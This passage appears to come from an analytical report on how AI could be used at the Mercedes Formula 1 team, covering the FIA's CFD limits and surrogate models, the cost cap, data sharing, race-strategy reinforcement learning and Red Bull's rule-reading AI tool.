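The computing limit covers the solver, the program that calculates the flow. The rules measure its use in allocation unit hours (AUh):

AUh = (cores × seconds × clock speed in GHz) ÷ 3,600

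A core is one of the separate calculating units in a processor, and its clock speed is its number of ticks per second. A simulation that runs on 1,000 cores at 3 GHz for 10 hours (36,000 seconds) uses 1,000 × 36,000 × 3 ÷ 3,600 = 30,000 AUh. One MAUh is a million AUh, so the simulation uses 0.03 MAUh.

At that rate Mercedes could run 140 simulations per period, enough for a tenth of the 1,400 new geometries it may test. To test all 1,400, it would have to limit each to an average of 3,000 AUh, or one hour on the same 1,000 cores. That hour would have to cover every ride height and steering angle it wanted to check, so the team has to choose between many rough simulations and a few detailed ones. A surrogate may ease that choice, because engineers can train it on rough simulations of many shapes and then correct it with a few detailed ones.

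The formula also leaves out how much work a core does in each tick. A team gains by picking processors that do more per tick or writing a solver that needs fewer calculations. HPE reports a "significant gain" in CFD performance since Mercedes switched to its new servers, but HPE has a commercial interest in promoting them. A partner such as Microsoft could not give the team a secret chip for its solver, because any type of computer a team nominates for that use must also be available to the other teams.

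Mercedes also cannot easily get training data outside its allowance. Teams may run extra simulations of a shape that is more than 30 months old, or of one that the FIA supplies to every team, but only to improve their simulation methods and without altering the shape. In early 2027, a shape that old will date from mid-2024 or earlier, when the cars still had tunnels under the floor. If an outside company simulates a Formula 1 car and passes the results to a team, the simulations count against that team's limits, even if the company ran them for its own purposes. On a plain reading, if Microsoft simulated thousands of Mercedes front wings and gave the team a model trained on the results, those simulations would count against the team's limits. Teams may not pool their restricted test data either. Noble reports that from 2027, sister businesses such as Mercedes Applied Science, which works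 on projects outside the sport, may not pass any knowledge to their Formula 1 teams.

The FIA does not count aerodynamic measurements from a race weekend or an official track test as restricted testing, so engineers can use them to train or correct a model. But these measurements cover only the few shapes that the team has built and raced.

### Does a prediction for a new shape count as a test?

These FIA rules cover AI in Article F4.4.1(c), which divides a restricted CFD simulation into three stages. Pre-processing sets up the cells, the solver calculates the flow, and post-processing turns the solution into pictures and useful figures. Post-processing includes "any form or application of machine learning, deep learning or artificial intelligence" that is based on simulation results.

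The computing limit applies only to the solver, so it is fairly clear that the computing a team uses to train and run a surrogate does not count towards its MAUh. Solvers must run on CPU cores, the ordinary processors of a computer, but post-processing need not. A team may therefore train its models on graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI, limited mainly by what it can spend under the cost cap.

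It is much less clear whether a design uses up one of Mercedes' 1,400 test geometries if the team only predicts its performance with a surrogate. For example, the team could simulate 1,000 front wings, train a surrogate on the results and use it to predict the forces on another wing that it never simulates.

The wording of the limit suggests that the extra wing does not count towards it. Article F4.6.1 caps the number of new test geometries "used for solve", and the extra wing never reaches a solver. Article F4.4.1 also requires a team to count a new geometry each time it makes a forbidden change to the shape during the solver stage, but it has no such requirement for post-processing.

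The FIA's treatment of adjoint simulations also suggests that it accepts that a team can learn something about one shape by simulating another. An adjoint simulation is an additional calculation that shows how the downforce would change if each point on the car's surface moved slightly in or out, so it tells engineers about many shapes they have not simulated. The FIA classes it as part of the solver, so the computing counts, but no rule makes the team count each of those shapes as another geometry.

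There are good arguments on the other side, though. Article F4.1.2 defines restricted testing broadly, to include any numerical simulation of a car or part of one that a team uses to "measure, observe or infer" the forces and pressures that the airflow causes. A surrogate's prediction could well count, and the extra wing would then be a separate test geometry. If the prediction is instead post-processing of the earlier simulations, it is part of a restricted simulation, during which a team may change the car's ride height, steering, wing flap angles and a few other things, but not the shape of its wing.

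Article F4.1.3(a) is even more awkward for surrogates. It bars teams from using "boundary conditions or similar" to work out the effect of combining two test geometries without counting a further one. Boundary conditions are the values that engineers set at the edges of a simulation, such as the speed of the incoming air. If Mercedes simulated a new wing with its old floor, and its old wing with a new floor, a surrogate trained on both simulations could predict how the new wing and the new floor would work together. The FIA wants teams to count a further geometry to learn this. Whether a neural network counts as "similar" to a boundary condition is a legal question.

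On balance, the text supports the view that a prediction does not count against the limit on geometries, because the sentence that sets the limit is specific and the definitions that suggest otherwise are general. It is less clear whether every such prediction is allowed, especially for combinations of parts. The FIA may have settled the matter in its guidance documents to teams, but no public guidance on it has surfaced. Outsiders can't settle it from team practice either, because teams don't publish how they count.

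If predictions don't count toward the geometry allowance, a team can screen a million wings per period and use its 1,400 geometries on the best. If each prediction counts as much as a full simulation, engineers would have little reason to screen designs with a surrogate model. They could still use AI to study simulations they had already run, or to predict how a simulated car would behave at other ride heights.

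### Graphics processors from 2028

The FIA has also promised rules that will allow solvers to use GPU cores from 1 January 2028. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that work at the same time, which suits a calculation that repeats the same steps in millions of cells.

The present formula would not work for GPUs. A GPU with 10,000 cores at 2 GHz would use 20,000 AUh in an hour, nearly seven times as much as the 1,000 CPU cores in the earlier example, although a GPU core does much less than a CPU core. The FIA will need another way to measure computing, and the June 2026 issue does not contain one. Neural Concept points out that teams will also have to rewrite their solver software to benefit from the change.

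Faster simulation could improve surrogate models or make them less necessary. If the FIA keeps the number of test geometries the same but lets teams simulate each in more detail, the surrogates will have better data to learn from. If simulations need so little computing that only the geometry limit constrains teams, a surrogate's speed will matter little, and its value will depend almost entirely on whether predictions for new shapes count toward that limit. The FIA could also cancel out the gain by tightening the computing limit, since it reserves the right to revise the CFD limits as simulation methods advance.

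If Lee starts early in 2027, the team will be preparing for GPUs during the first year of his expected contract and using them during the optional second year. Moving scientific software to new hardware is close to his training in compilers, although he has not mentioned this work in connection with Mercedes.

### Physics outside the aerodynamic limits

These restrictions don't cover some of the car's physics problems, most clearly those of the engine. The FIA treats any simulation of the flow from the air intake, through the engine and out of the exhaust as a power unit simulation, which Article F4 does not limit. A team could train a surrogate model of combustion on as many simulations as it can afford.

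Article F5 does limit physical engine tests. A manufacturer may declare up to three test benches for complete engines and three for single-cylinder engines, plus a few for the gearbox, the whole car and the electrical system. It also has a yearly allowance of hours for running an engine above 7,500 revolutions per minute, with extra hours if its engine lags behind the best. Tests of the battery and electric motor on their own benches have no limit on hours. So simulation is unrestricted, but some of the measurements needed to check it are limited, and a surrogate could help choose which engine tests to run. It is not known whether Lee's job would extend to the engine.

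AI could also be applied to vehicle dynamics, the study of how the tyres, suspension and weight of the car determine its movement. Calculating how a stiffer spring would change a car's balance in a corner does not involve simulating air, so it uses none of the aerodynamic allowance. Tyres are probably the most promising subject for machine learning. Their grip depends on temperature, wear, load and the track surface, which affect one another in ways that are hard to capture in an equation. A model could learn the relationship from telemetry, but this would be difficult because the FIA restricts track testing, which gives teams few chances to run their cars, and because many of these conditions change together on any one lap.

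The limits cover only some cooling work. A team may test radiators and brakes in a wind tunnel without using its allowance, as long as the tests reveal nothing about the bodywork's aerodynamic performance. In CFD, it may change certain parts around the brakes to improve brake cooling without the change counting as a new test geometry. Simulations of cooling air elsewhere on the car count like any others, because a larger radiator opening also changes downforce and drag.

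Nearly all of this work must stop twice a year, when every team closes for about two weeks in July or August and for nine days from 24 December. During those breaks, teams may not use computers for CFD, and employees and consultants may not work on design or development. If Lee's work on the physics of the car counts as development, he would have to stop too.

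## Sharing data across the team and modelling its spending

Lee's second task is to break down what Herrera calls "organizational and data silos". A data silo is a store of information that one department can use and others can't, because they lack permission, can't read the format or don't know it exists. Neither Lee nor Mercedes has said which silos he would start with.

### Following a tyre temperature through the team

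Tyre temperature is a useful example because so many people in a team need it. Cold rubber slides, and overheated rubber loses grip and wears out quickly. A Formula 1 car typically has infrared sensors that read the surface of the tread and a sensor inside each wheel that measures the air pressure in the tyre. The car sends the readings to the garage by radio, and the team passes them on to the factory. Teams don't publish how they handle the data after that, but each department needs it in a different form:

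| Who needs it | What they need | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Race engineer | The temperature of each tyre now, to advise the driver | Gaps in the radio signal |
| Simulator group | Settings that make a virtual tyre heat up like the real one | The sensors read the surface, but the virtual tyre also needs the temperature deeper in the rubber |
| Suspension designer | The effect of a new part on tyre temperature over several races | Old files use other names for the same reading, and the designer may not have permission to open them |

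Suppose Mercedes fits a new rear suspension in May and the rear tyres run 5°C cooler at the next race. Its designer wants to know whether the new parts caused the drop. The tyre temperatures are in the telemetry archive, but the list of parts on each car is in a manufacturing system and the track temperature is in a weather log. An instruction to the driver to go easy on the tyres may survive only in a recording of the team radio. To work out the cause, the designer needs all four records matched lap by lap.

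Data from two systems can be matched incorrectly if their clocks differ. A car at 250 km/h travels about 35 metres in half a second, so a difference of that size could lead the designer to attribute heat from braking to the corner that follows.

Much of the repair is dull work. The team has to agree on names and units, give every car, lap and part an identifier that all systems share, and decide who may approve access. Current AI models can write most of the conversion code, match columns that have different names and make radio recordings searchable, so the technical part takes much less work than it used to.

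The permissions are harder because some exist for good reasons. Engineers move between rival teams and take their knowledge with them, so a team has reason to show each person only what the job requires. A department may also hold back raw readings because it knows which sensors are faulty and outsiders don't. Only managers can settle such questions, and an advisor with the team leadership's backing could push them to.

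### What the Microsoft partnership provides

The January 2026 partnership covers some of the same areas. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, is meant to supplement the team's computers at the factory and the track. The partners plan to use it for simulation, performance analysis, race strategy models and "cross-team analytics", which probably means analysis that combines data from several departments. The team already used GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and jointly editing code, and Microsoft 365 for office work, and it plans to use both more widely. The announcement doesn't mention HPE, which supplies the team's CFD servers, so it is unclear how the team will divide its simulations between its own machines and Azure.

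Each Mercedes car carries more than 400 sensors that generate over 1.1 million data points per second, according to Microsoft. That is about 2,750 readings per second from the average sensor, and nearly 4 billion from one car in an hour of running, too many for anyone to look through by hand. But the totals are a poor guide to how much of the data is useful, since a few readings per second would be enough for something that changes as slowly as the temperature inside a tyre.

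Most of the announcement is about what the partners will do. The main finished work it describes is a trial of "virtual sensors", in which the team used live sensor data and Azure. A virtual sensor is a program that uses the car's measurements to estimate something the car doesn't measure directly.

For example, a tyre's pressure sensor can also be used to measure the temperature of the air inside. The air's volume barely changes, so its pressure rises in proportion to its absolute temperature. If the absolute pressure is 2.50 bar at 90°C (363 kelvin) and rises to 2.57 bar, the new temperature is 363 × 2.57 ÷ 2.50 = 373 kelvin, or 100°C. For quantities without a simple formula, engineers can fit a real sensor during a test, train a model to predict its readings from the other sensors, and then race without that sensor.

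The partners said the trial let the team start testing without waiting for new computers of its own, and let it rent more computing power when demand rose and less when it fell. They did not say what the virtual sensors estimated, how accurate they were or whether the team has used them in a race. The version on the team's website is nearly word for word the same, so it isn't independent evidence. Mercedes won both titles in the first year of the partnership, but the change in technical rules is a more obvious explanation, and the engineers must have designed most of the car before January.

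### An advisor from the supplier

Lee's 16 years at Microsoft would be useful to a team that relies on its products. He should know which of them work well, which don't live up to their marketing, and whom to call when something breaks. A Microsoft salesperson could offer some of that, but would have less reason to be frank about the products' weaknesses.

Lee's ties to Microsoft also create a conflict of interest. Advice on how departments should share data can easily become advice on which company's software to buy. Lee may favour the tools he knows, even if he has no financial interest in them. He may have one, since large technology companies usually pay executives partly in shares, but whether he will keep any Microsoft shares is not public.

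Neither company is known to have addressed this. Herrera's article doesn't raise it, and the partnership announcement came out almost nine months before Lee's plan became public. The usual remedies are simple. Lee could tell the team about any remaining financial ties to Microsoft, and Mercedes could leave decisions on Microsoft contracts to other people. The team may have arranged this privately or intend to once Lee has a contract.

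### The cost cap

Any new data system also has to fit within the cost cap. The FIA's *Section D* (2026), the part of the rules on team spending, sets the 2026 cap at $215 million, or about £170 million at the FIA's fixed exchange rate. The cap rises by $1.8 million for each race beyond 24, so it did not rise for the 23-race season. From 2027 the FIA will also adjust it for inflation. Companies that make engines have a separate cap for that work.

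A team starts with all its costs for the calendar year, takes out those the FIA excludes and makes a series of adjustments. Broadly, what remains is the cost of designing, making, testing and racing the car:

| Spending | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Designing, making and testing parts | Yes |
| Cloud computing for simulations of the car | Yes |
| Backup computing for use after a cyberattack or disaster | Not the first $1.5 million |
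| Drivers' pay | No |
| The three highest-paid other people | No |
| Marketing, legal work, accounting and recruitment | No |
| Buildings and rent | No |
| Flights and hotels for races | No |
| Engines bought for the car | No, up to the FIA's maximum price |
| Staff bonuses for the championship result | No, up to a limit ($14.5 million at most for the champions) |

When a cost counts towards the cap also matters. Research and development counts in the year the team does the work, even if the part doesn't race until the next season. A server the team buys counts gradually, as it loses value, while a cloud bill counts in full for the year. So renting from Azure and buying from HPE can use up different amounts of one year's cap even if they cost the same overall.

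Overspending can bring a fine and sporting penalties, but a team also loses out by spending too little. From 2027 it may carry over at most $2 million of unused allowance from the previous year. The FIA has until 30 November to confirm the amount, when the season it applies to is nearly over. If the FIA hasn't finished its review by then, the team can't carry anything over. A team that holds $5 million in reserve because it doesn't trust its own forecast therefore loses at least $3 million of development spending.

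In August 2026, while Mercedes led both championships, Wolff said the team would have to be "strategic" about when to introduce upgrades because of the cost cap (Cooper, 2026, *Toto Wolff reveals ‘strategic’ Mercedes upgrade plan*).

The FIA is letting every team spend an extra $3 million across 2027 and 2028 on changes to the engine and on fitting them to the car. Each team must decide by 30 November 2027 how to split it between the two years. That decision depends on a forecast of the team's costs for all of 2028. If Lee starts over the winter, he will probably still be at Mercedes when the team makes it.

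### Choosing between two upgrades

The third of Lee's tasks includes financial models. The most valuable one would probably predict both the cost of an upgrade and how much faster it would make the car. In this invented example, a team has $2 million left for upgrades in the middle of the season and can't afford both of these:

| | Front wing | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining design work and new parts | $1.3 million | $1.5 million |
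| Unused old spares that become obsolete | $0.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Cost under the cap | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |
| Gain per lap if it works | 0.10 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| Chance that it works | 90% | 70% |
| Races left once it is ready | 12 | 8 |
| Score (gain × chance × races) | 1.08 | 0.90 |

The row for old spares reflects how the FIA treats parts. A spare kept for future use doesn't count until the team first uses it, but if an upgrade makes it obsolete, its whole cost counts at once. Money already spent researching the two designs is left out because neither choice can recover it.

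The floor would make the car faster, but the wing has the higher score and leaves $0.6 million for something else. That ranking could easily change, though. If the factory could finish the floor two races sooner, the floor's score would rise to 1.12, above the wing's. The floor would also score slightly higher than the wing if its chance of working were 85% instead of 70%.

So the choice depends on an estimate from the aerodynamicists, a delivery date from the factory, a count of spares from the stores and a budget from the finance department. If any of these is out of date, the team may pick the wrong upgrade. Lee's second and third tasks overlap here, and connecting the four sources may well help more than a more sophisticated formula.

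The score also gives every tenth of a second the same value. A car that is already half a second clear of the field gains few points from another tenth, while a car in a tight group may gain several places. The team would have to add a race strategy model to turn lap time into points.

Machine learning has less data to learn from here than in aerodynamics, because a team races far fewer upgrades than it simulates, and each one differs from the last. A simple record of predicted and measured gains could be more useful than a neural network. If past floors had delivered only 60% of their predicted gain on average, the team could scale down the next prediction before spending the money. The record would still be noisy, because wind, fuel load and tyre wear can easily hide a gain of a tenth of a second.

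### How Lee's fee and a sponsor's services would count

Lee's fee would count toward the cap even if he worked as an outside advisor, unless one of the exclusions applied. The FIA's definition of pay includes fees to people who aren't employees.

The team leaves the pay of its three highest-paid people out of its counted costs. If Lee became one of them, the person he displaced would count instead. Hiring him therefore adds either his fee or the pay of the current third-highest earner, whichever is lower. For example, if that person receives $2 million, a $1 million fee for Lee would add $1 million to the counted costs, and a $3 million fee would add $2 million. Lee's fee is not public.

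The exclusion for finance work covers "internal financial analysis", but only where the team can identify the cost separately, without dividing up a larger sum. A separate contract for financial modelling might qualify, but one fee for all four of Lee's tasks would not, since he would also work on the physics of the car. It is doubtful whether a model that predicts lap time is financial analysis at all, because half of it is engineering.

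Free services from a sponsor don't get around the cap either. If a company provides computing in return for advertising on the car, the FIA treats the deal as an exchange, and the team must count the computing it uses for the car at the contract price or the fair market value, whichever is higher. If Microsoft charged $1 million for computing that would cost other customers $5 million, Mercedes would have to count $5 million. (These figures are invented because the partners haven't published their terms.) The same rule probably applies to an engineer on loan from a sponsor.

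A gift with nothing in return doesn't clearly fit the FIA's definition of an exchange, but that hardly matters for Microsoft, which gets its logo on the car. Mercedes therefore has a reason to question Microsoft's offers, even when they cost no cash, because every dollar of computing it accepts for the car is one it can't spend on parts.

### Separating Formula 1 staff from other staff

From 2027, Lee will have to leave one barrier inside the company in place. New rules, which the FIA's World Motor Sport Council approved in October 2026, are meant to stop teams from having people work on the Formula 1 car while officially employed in another department (Coop, 2026, *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*).

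Several teams have businesses that use racing technology on products such as yachts and bicycles, as Mercedes does with Applied Science. Rivals suspected that engineers in such businesses were helping to improve the racing cars while their salaries stayed outside the cap, although nobody proved it. The FIA had already made teams count the full salary of anyone who contributed to the Formula 1 car, but a designer could still pick up ideas from a colleague at the next desk who worked on other projects.

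The new rules run to 12 pages. Noble describes these main requirements:

- **Buildings.** Formula 1 staff and other staff must work in separate areas with electronic locks, and teams must keep the entry records for three years. The two groups may use the same wind tunnel or simulator at different times. They may share a canteen but not do their main work there.
- **Computers.** Neither group may have access to the other's IT systems.
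- **Information.** The Formula 1 team may pass on some knowledge in limited circumstances. Nothing may flow back to it.
- **People.** Anyone who moves to the Formula 1 side must first spend three months doing no work for either side, followed by 12 months on Formula 1 alone. Anyone who moves the other way must also stay there for 12 months, and their salary still counts towards the cap for the year of the move.

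By June, the FIA had set the penalty for breaking these rules, although the article meant to contain them was still blank in its operational rules. If someone doesn't fully comply in 2027, their team must add three times that person's pay to the costs counted under the cap. From 2028, it must add six times. An engineer paid $200,000 who didn't fully comply would use up $600,000 of the cap in 2027 and $1.2 million in 2028.

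Lee can still connect departments within the Formula 1 team, so the tyre example isn't affected, but the whole company can't share a single data store. An AI assistant that searches every document would be a particular risk, because it could answer a Formula 1 engineer's question with something from an Applied Science file, and the engineer might never know. The safest approach is to run separate assistants on separate systems. A model trained on Applied Science data could also reveal knowledge from it to the Formula 1 team, so Mercedes would be wise to keep the models separate too.

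Lee would be coming from outside the company, so the three-month wait shouldn't apply to him. But he couldn't advise the Formula 1 team and also spend a day a week at Applied Science.

The position of the engine staff at Brixworth is less clear. The financial rules treat supplying engines as separate from running the team, but the 2027 version also refers to a "Non-Restricted Workforce" that Formula 1 staff may share offices and computers with. Noble doesn't say who is in this group. If the engine staff aren't, Lee would find it much harder to bring engine and car data together.

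The FIA has also been working on rules for teams with close ties to one another. Nikolas Tombazis, its single-seater director, says in The Race's *F1's clampdown on A/B teams revealed* that the rules would separate these teams' computers and premises so that the teams can't share designs. Mercedes sells engines to three rivals, and it is not yet clear whether that would count as a close tie.

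## Predicting races and advising people under time pressure

Lee's third task includes predictive models as well as financial ones. Herrera doesn't say what the predictive models would be for, but they would most likely predict races. The Microsoft partnership already covers race strategy models, and once a race has started, the team can't improve the car, so its main decisions are which tyres to fit and when.

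### How a race strategy model works

Teams have three types of dry-weather tyre at each race. The soft tyre is the fastest at first but wears out soonest, the hard tyre is slower but lasts longest, and the medium is in between on both. In a dry race, each driver must use at least two of the three, which means at least one pit stop.

The simplest calculation is how many laps a driver needs to make up the time lost in a stop. Suppose a driver loses 22 seconds by stopping, mostly because the car has to drive slowly through the pit lane, and new tyres would make the car 1.2 seconds a lap faster for the rest of the race. The driver would make up the time in about 18 laps (22 ÷ 1.2 = 18.3). With only ten laps left, the driver would do better to stay out.

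Real tyres lose speed gradually, so a strategy model predicts each lap separately. A simple version is:

Lap time = base time + (wear rate × tyre age) + (fuel effect × laps of fuel left) + time lost in traffic

Take an invented race of 57 laps in which a stop costs 22 seconds and every set of tyres wears at the same rate. The table gives the total time a driver loses to wear and stops, if the stops divide the race as evenly as possible:

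| Time lost per lap of tyre age | One stop | Two stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds | 76.9 seconds | 79.9 seconds |
| 0.08 seconds | 84.7 seconds | 85.0 seconds |
| 0.09 seconds | 92.6 seconds | 90.2 seconds |

At the middle wear rate, the two plans are only 0.3 seconds apart after 57 laps. If the rate is a hundredth of a second higher or lower, one plan is faster by two or three seconds, so the team needs a very accurate estimate of wear.

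Fuel makes wear harder to measure, because the car gets lighter and faster as it burns fuel. If this saves 0.05 seconds a lap while wear adds 0.08, lap times rise by only 0.03 seconds a lap, and an engineer who looked only at lap times would see less than half of the effect of wear. Fuel adds about the same time under both plans, so it hardly affects the choice between them.

Traffic affects the choice. A driver who leaves the pits behind a slower car and loses 0.8 seconds a lap for five laps loses four seconds in total, far more than the gap between the two plans at the middle rate. The model therefore has to predict where every other car will be and when it will pit.

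Those other teams also respond. One common move is the "undercut", in which a driver stops for new tyres before the car in front. Suppose the driver is one second behind and, after stopping, does a lap 1.2 seconds faster than the rival on old tyres. The rival then comes out 0.2 seconds behind after stopping a lap later.

### Safety cars and simulated races

Much of a race depends on chance. The biggest surprise is often a safety car, which officials send out after an accident to lead the field slowly until the track is clear. A driver then loses less time by making a pit stop, because the cars that stay on the track are moving slowly.

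In the earlier example, a driver loses 22 seconds by stopping, but would lose only 12 under a safety car. A car has just broken down beside the track, and the engineers think there is a 20% chance of a safety car soon. Waiting for it saves 0.20 × 10 = 2 seconds on average, so it is worthwhile only if the driver would lose less than 2 seconds by doing the extra laps on old tyres.

The answer depends on what "soon" means. If the whole 20% chance falls on the next lap, the driver should wait, because staying out for that lap saves 2 seconds on average and loses 1.2 on old tyres. If the chance is spread evenly over the next five laps, it is about 4.4% per lap. Waiting a lap then saves only 0.44 seconds on average, so the driver should stop now.

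A race has too many possibilities of this kind to work out by hand. Teams use Monte Carlo simulation, which means playing out the race many times with different random events:

1. The program starts from the current positions, gaps and tyre ages, or from the expected starting order.
2. On each lap it draws random numbers to decide whether a safety car comes out, a stop goes wrong or one car passes another.
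3. It records where everyone finishes.
4. It repeats this thousands of times for each pit-stop plan, and the strategists compare the results.

Red Bull runs close to four billion such simulations before a race weekend, according to Computer Weekly's *How Oracle Red Bull Racing is driving Formula 1 into the future*. The software company Oracle, the team's main sponsor, says Red Bull runs a million per second during races. Mercedes draws on more than ten million race-day simulations to make a decision, Scott reports.

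A million simulated races give more precision than anyone needs for one plan. If a driver's finishing position typically varies by three places from one simulated race to the next, a thousand races give the average to within about 0.1 of a place, and a million to within 0.003. The extra runs are useful for covering many different situations in advance, but they don't correct a wrong wear rate or a bad guess about what rivals will do.

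According to Coop (2026), in *Red Bull make unbelievable claim about Max Verstappen*, the computers had not predicted Max Verstappen's climb from 21st to second in São Paulo in November 2026. A single surprise is poor evidence against a model, since a one-in-a-thousand event should happen now and then. But if the team simulated millions of races and none included a similar climb, the simulations were probably too orderly.

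### Training a model to choose the stops

Another drawback of Monte Carlo simulation is that people have to think of the plans first. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Formula One Race Strategy*, Thomas, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that step. Four of the nine authors worked for Mercedes and the others for Imperial College London. Mercedes supplied its race simulator and the strategy model used for comparison.

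In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The researchers' program, RSRL, controls one car in the simulator. On every lap it either stays out or stops for soft, medium or hard tyres. Its inputs include the current tyres and their wear, the gaps to other cars, how much of the race is over and whether there is a safety car.

At the finish, the program receives 100 times the championship points for its position, so a win earns 2,500 and anything below tenth earns nothing. It also gets 1 for an ordinary lap, loses 10 for each pit stop after the one the rules require, and loses 1,000 for a plan that breaks the rules or calls for tyres the team doesn't have.

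A neural network estimates how much reward each of the four choices will bring by the end of the race. After a simulated lap, training moves the estimate towards this target:

Target = reward for this lap + 0.99 × estimated value of the best choice on the next lap

At first the program chooses at random, but the share of random choices falls over time to 0.5%. Because each lap's estimate depends on the next lap's, the reward at the finish gradually affects the estimates for earlier laps. The network also keeps a memory of previous laps, which it needs to detect whether the car is catching the one in front.

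For the main test, the researchers simulated the 2023 Bahrain Grand Prix 1,920 times, using a car whose pace gave it an expected finishing position of about 5.5. One of the two rival programs picked at random from the strategies that Formula 1's website listed for that race. The other was Mercedes's own model, which combines probabilities with rules of thumb.

The researchers also trained versions on one, two and nine tracks and tried them on 14:

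| Strategy | Average finish in Bahrain | Average finish over 14 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| RSRL trained for Bahrain | 5.33 | Not tested |
| RSRL trained on Japan only | 9.62 | 8.99 |
| RSRL trained on Japan and Bahrain | 6.47 | 10.75 |
| RSRL trained on nine tracks | 6.45 | 5.88 |
| Published strategies | 5.63 | 6.31 |
| Mercedes's model | 5.86 | 5.39 |

In Bahrain, RSRL finished an average of 0.30 places ahead of the published strategies. Over 1,920 races, this small gain is probably not luck. Fifth place earns two points more than sixth, so the gain is worth roughly 0.6 points per race for a car at that level. The result slightly overstates the method's performance because it comes from the version that did best on this race.

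Mercedes's model came last of the three in Bahrain but has the best average over the 14 tracks. The nine-track version of RSRL beat it on only four of the 14. Versions trained on fewer tracks sometimes made absurd choices elsewhere. In Abu Dhabi, the version trained only on Japan typically ran until about lap 38 and then made three pit stops in four laps.

King's College London's press release *AI-driven race strategy could give Formula One teams competitive advantage* (2026) brought the work wider attention in June. It gives the Bahrain figures and describes the simulated car as Lewis Hamilton's Mercedes, but leaves out the 14-track comparison. Antonio Rago, who led the research and has since moved to King's, says in the release that AI support may soon be crucial to winning championships. The 2025 results are too mixed to justify that claim, though a version trained for longer on each track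 might do better.

The researchers also trained and evaluated RSRL on different measures. In training, it earned no more for finishing 11th than for finishing 20th, but they scored it by average finishing position, which counts that difference as nine places. Average points would have been a fairer test and closer to what a team wants.

The researchers trained and tested RSRL in the same simulator, which is the most serious limit. If the simulator makes overtaking too easy, the program will learn to rely on overtaking and still get a good score. The researchers say RSRL could be connected to live race data, but the published tests are all simulated. In those tests, RSRL also controlled only one car, while a real team has two and can use one to help the other. The 2026 rules have since added decisions about electrical energy that were not part of the program's training on 2023 races.

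### Can the strategists see why?

A strategist with a few seconds to decide needs some reason to trust a recommendation. Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of explaining RSRL's choices, using its decision to stay out on lap 10 in Bahrain as their example.

The first method measures how much each input contributed to the choice. On lap 10, the lap number contributed most, and the gap to the car ahead also mattered.

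The second trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to copy the program. For lap 10, the questions included whether the race was less than 26% over and whether the lap times had begun to slow. The researchers report that the tree matched RSRL's decision on 92.6% of laps. Always predicting "stay out" would have matched 93.3%, because RSRL keeps the car out on most laps. Of the 342 laps on which RSRL called for a stop, the tree predicted a stop on only 52. Some of the misses may be stops it predicted a lap early or late, but this tree is a poor guide to the decisions a strategist cares about.

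The third looks for the smallest change that would have led to a different choice. On lap 10, RSRL would have stopped for soft tyres if the race had been about four and a half laps further on. That is close to lap 14, when Verstappen, who won the real race, stopped for soft tyres. This kind of explanation is probably the most useful to strategists on the pit wall, their trackside stand, because it shows them what to watch for.

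The researchers judged for themselves how easy the explanations were to understand. They reported no test in which strategists used them, so it is unknown whether the explanations would improve decisions.

### Red Bull's agent for reading the rules

Red Bull has gone further than a laboratory test, with an AI tool to help it decide whether to lodge a protest. A team has 30 minutes after the provisional race results are published to do so. The stewards, who judge incidents, consider past rulings in similar cases, so finding a precedent quickly helps. The Race's *Red Bull will now use AI for its F1 protest decisions* gives the example of Aston Martin, which won a review in 2023.

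Oracle (2025) announced a trial of the tool in March of that year. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches thousands of pages of past rulings for passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer based on them. This makes it easier to check an answer against its sources, but the search can miss the ruling that matters.

By February 2026, Red Bull's engineers could also ask the tool questions during a race. Laurent Mekies, the team principal, said they could ask how likely a driver was to avoid a penalty for keeping a place (Reuters, *Driven by data, Oracle and Red Bull extend F1 title partnership*, 2026). On the same day, Oracle (2026) announced a broader "strategy agent" meant to collect data automatically, interpret past and live race information, and give the engineers useful findings.

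The best-known example of its use is from the Italian Grand Prix at Monza in September 2025. On the first lap, Verstappen cut across the first chicane while fighting Lando Norris and kept the lead. He let Norris past at the start of the second lap, retook the lead on the fourth and won by 19.2 seconds.

Jack Harington, who manages Red Bull's technology partnerships, told CNBC in October 2026 that the AI agent had advised the team to give the place back. The advice went against the engineers' instinct, but they followed it, according to Tajthi's account of the interview in *A mesterséges intelligencia segítette győzelemhez Verstappent* (2026).

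Just after the race, Mekies told the story differently, crediting "the guys on the pit wall" with making their own assessment. Neither RacingNews365's *Red Bull explain 'difficult' Max Verstappen instruction after major Lando Norris flashpoint* nor GPblog's *How an 'unbelievable' Verstappen quashed Mekies' doubts after tough Monza call* quotes him on AI. Both accounts can be true if the engineers used the tool and then decided. But Harington gave his version 13 months later, and his job is to look after partnerships like the one with Oracle, which was reportedly worth $300 million over its first five years, according to Reuters.

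The Red Bull engineers also had a good precedent from their own team, which they would have remembered without a language model. Earlier in 2025, in Saudi Arabia, Verstappen cut the first corner and kept the lead from Oscar Piastri. He got a five-second penalty and finished second, 2.843 seconds behind Piastri.

The win also doesn't show that the advice was valuable. At the pace he showed, Verstappen would still have won comfortably at Monza if he had kept the place and received the same five-second penalty. The decision has to be judged on what the team knew on the first lap, and Mekies said they had no idea then whether their car would be faster than Norris's.

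Suppose the chance of a five-second penalty was 80%. Keeping the place would then lose Verstappen 4 seconds on average. Giving it back might lose him one second immediately, plus any further time lost if he couldn't get past again. Past rulings help estimate the first loss, but the second depends on the speed of the two cars, which a search through rulings can't provide. That is one reason to combine the rule-reading tool with a race strategy model.

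Red Bull could check the first estimate by running the tool on old incidents with the stewards' decisions removed. If the tool gave an 80% chance of a penalty in 50 of those incidents, about 40 should have ended in a penalty. The team has published no such test.

Harington has also described the tool in different ways. In Tajthi's account, he says it already makes decisions for the team, but around the end of the 2025 season he told Computer Weekly that it "informs the human decision". The second description fits better, at least in Monza, because the engineers could have ignored the advice.

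Other teams are working on similar tools. Tajthi notes that McLaren has one, based on Google's Gemini, for searching and comparing the rules. It isn't public whether McLaren consulted the tool before Norris's penalty in Abu Dhabi. Williams uses Anthropic's Claude to support team operations and race strategy, according to TechCentral.

### Lee's comparison with medicine

Lee told Herrera that in both health care and Formula 1, highly trained people work together and have to make important decisions quickly "with a deficit of information". For him, the question is how to introduce AI so that it helps them without distracting them.

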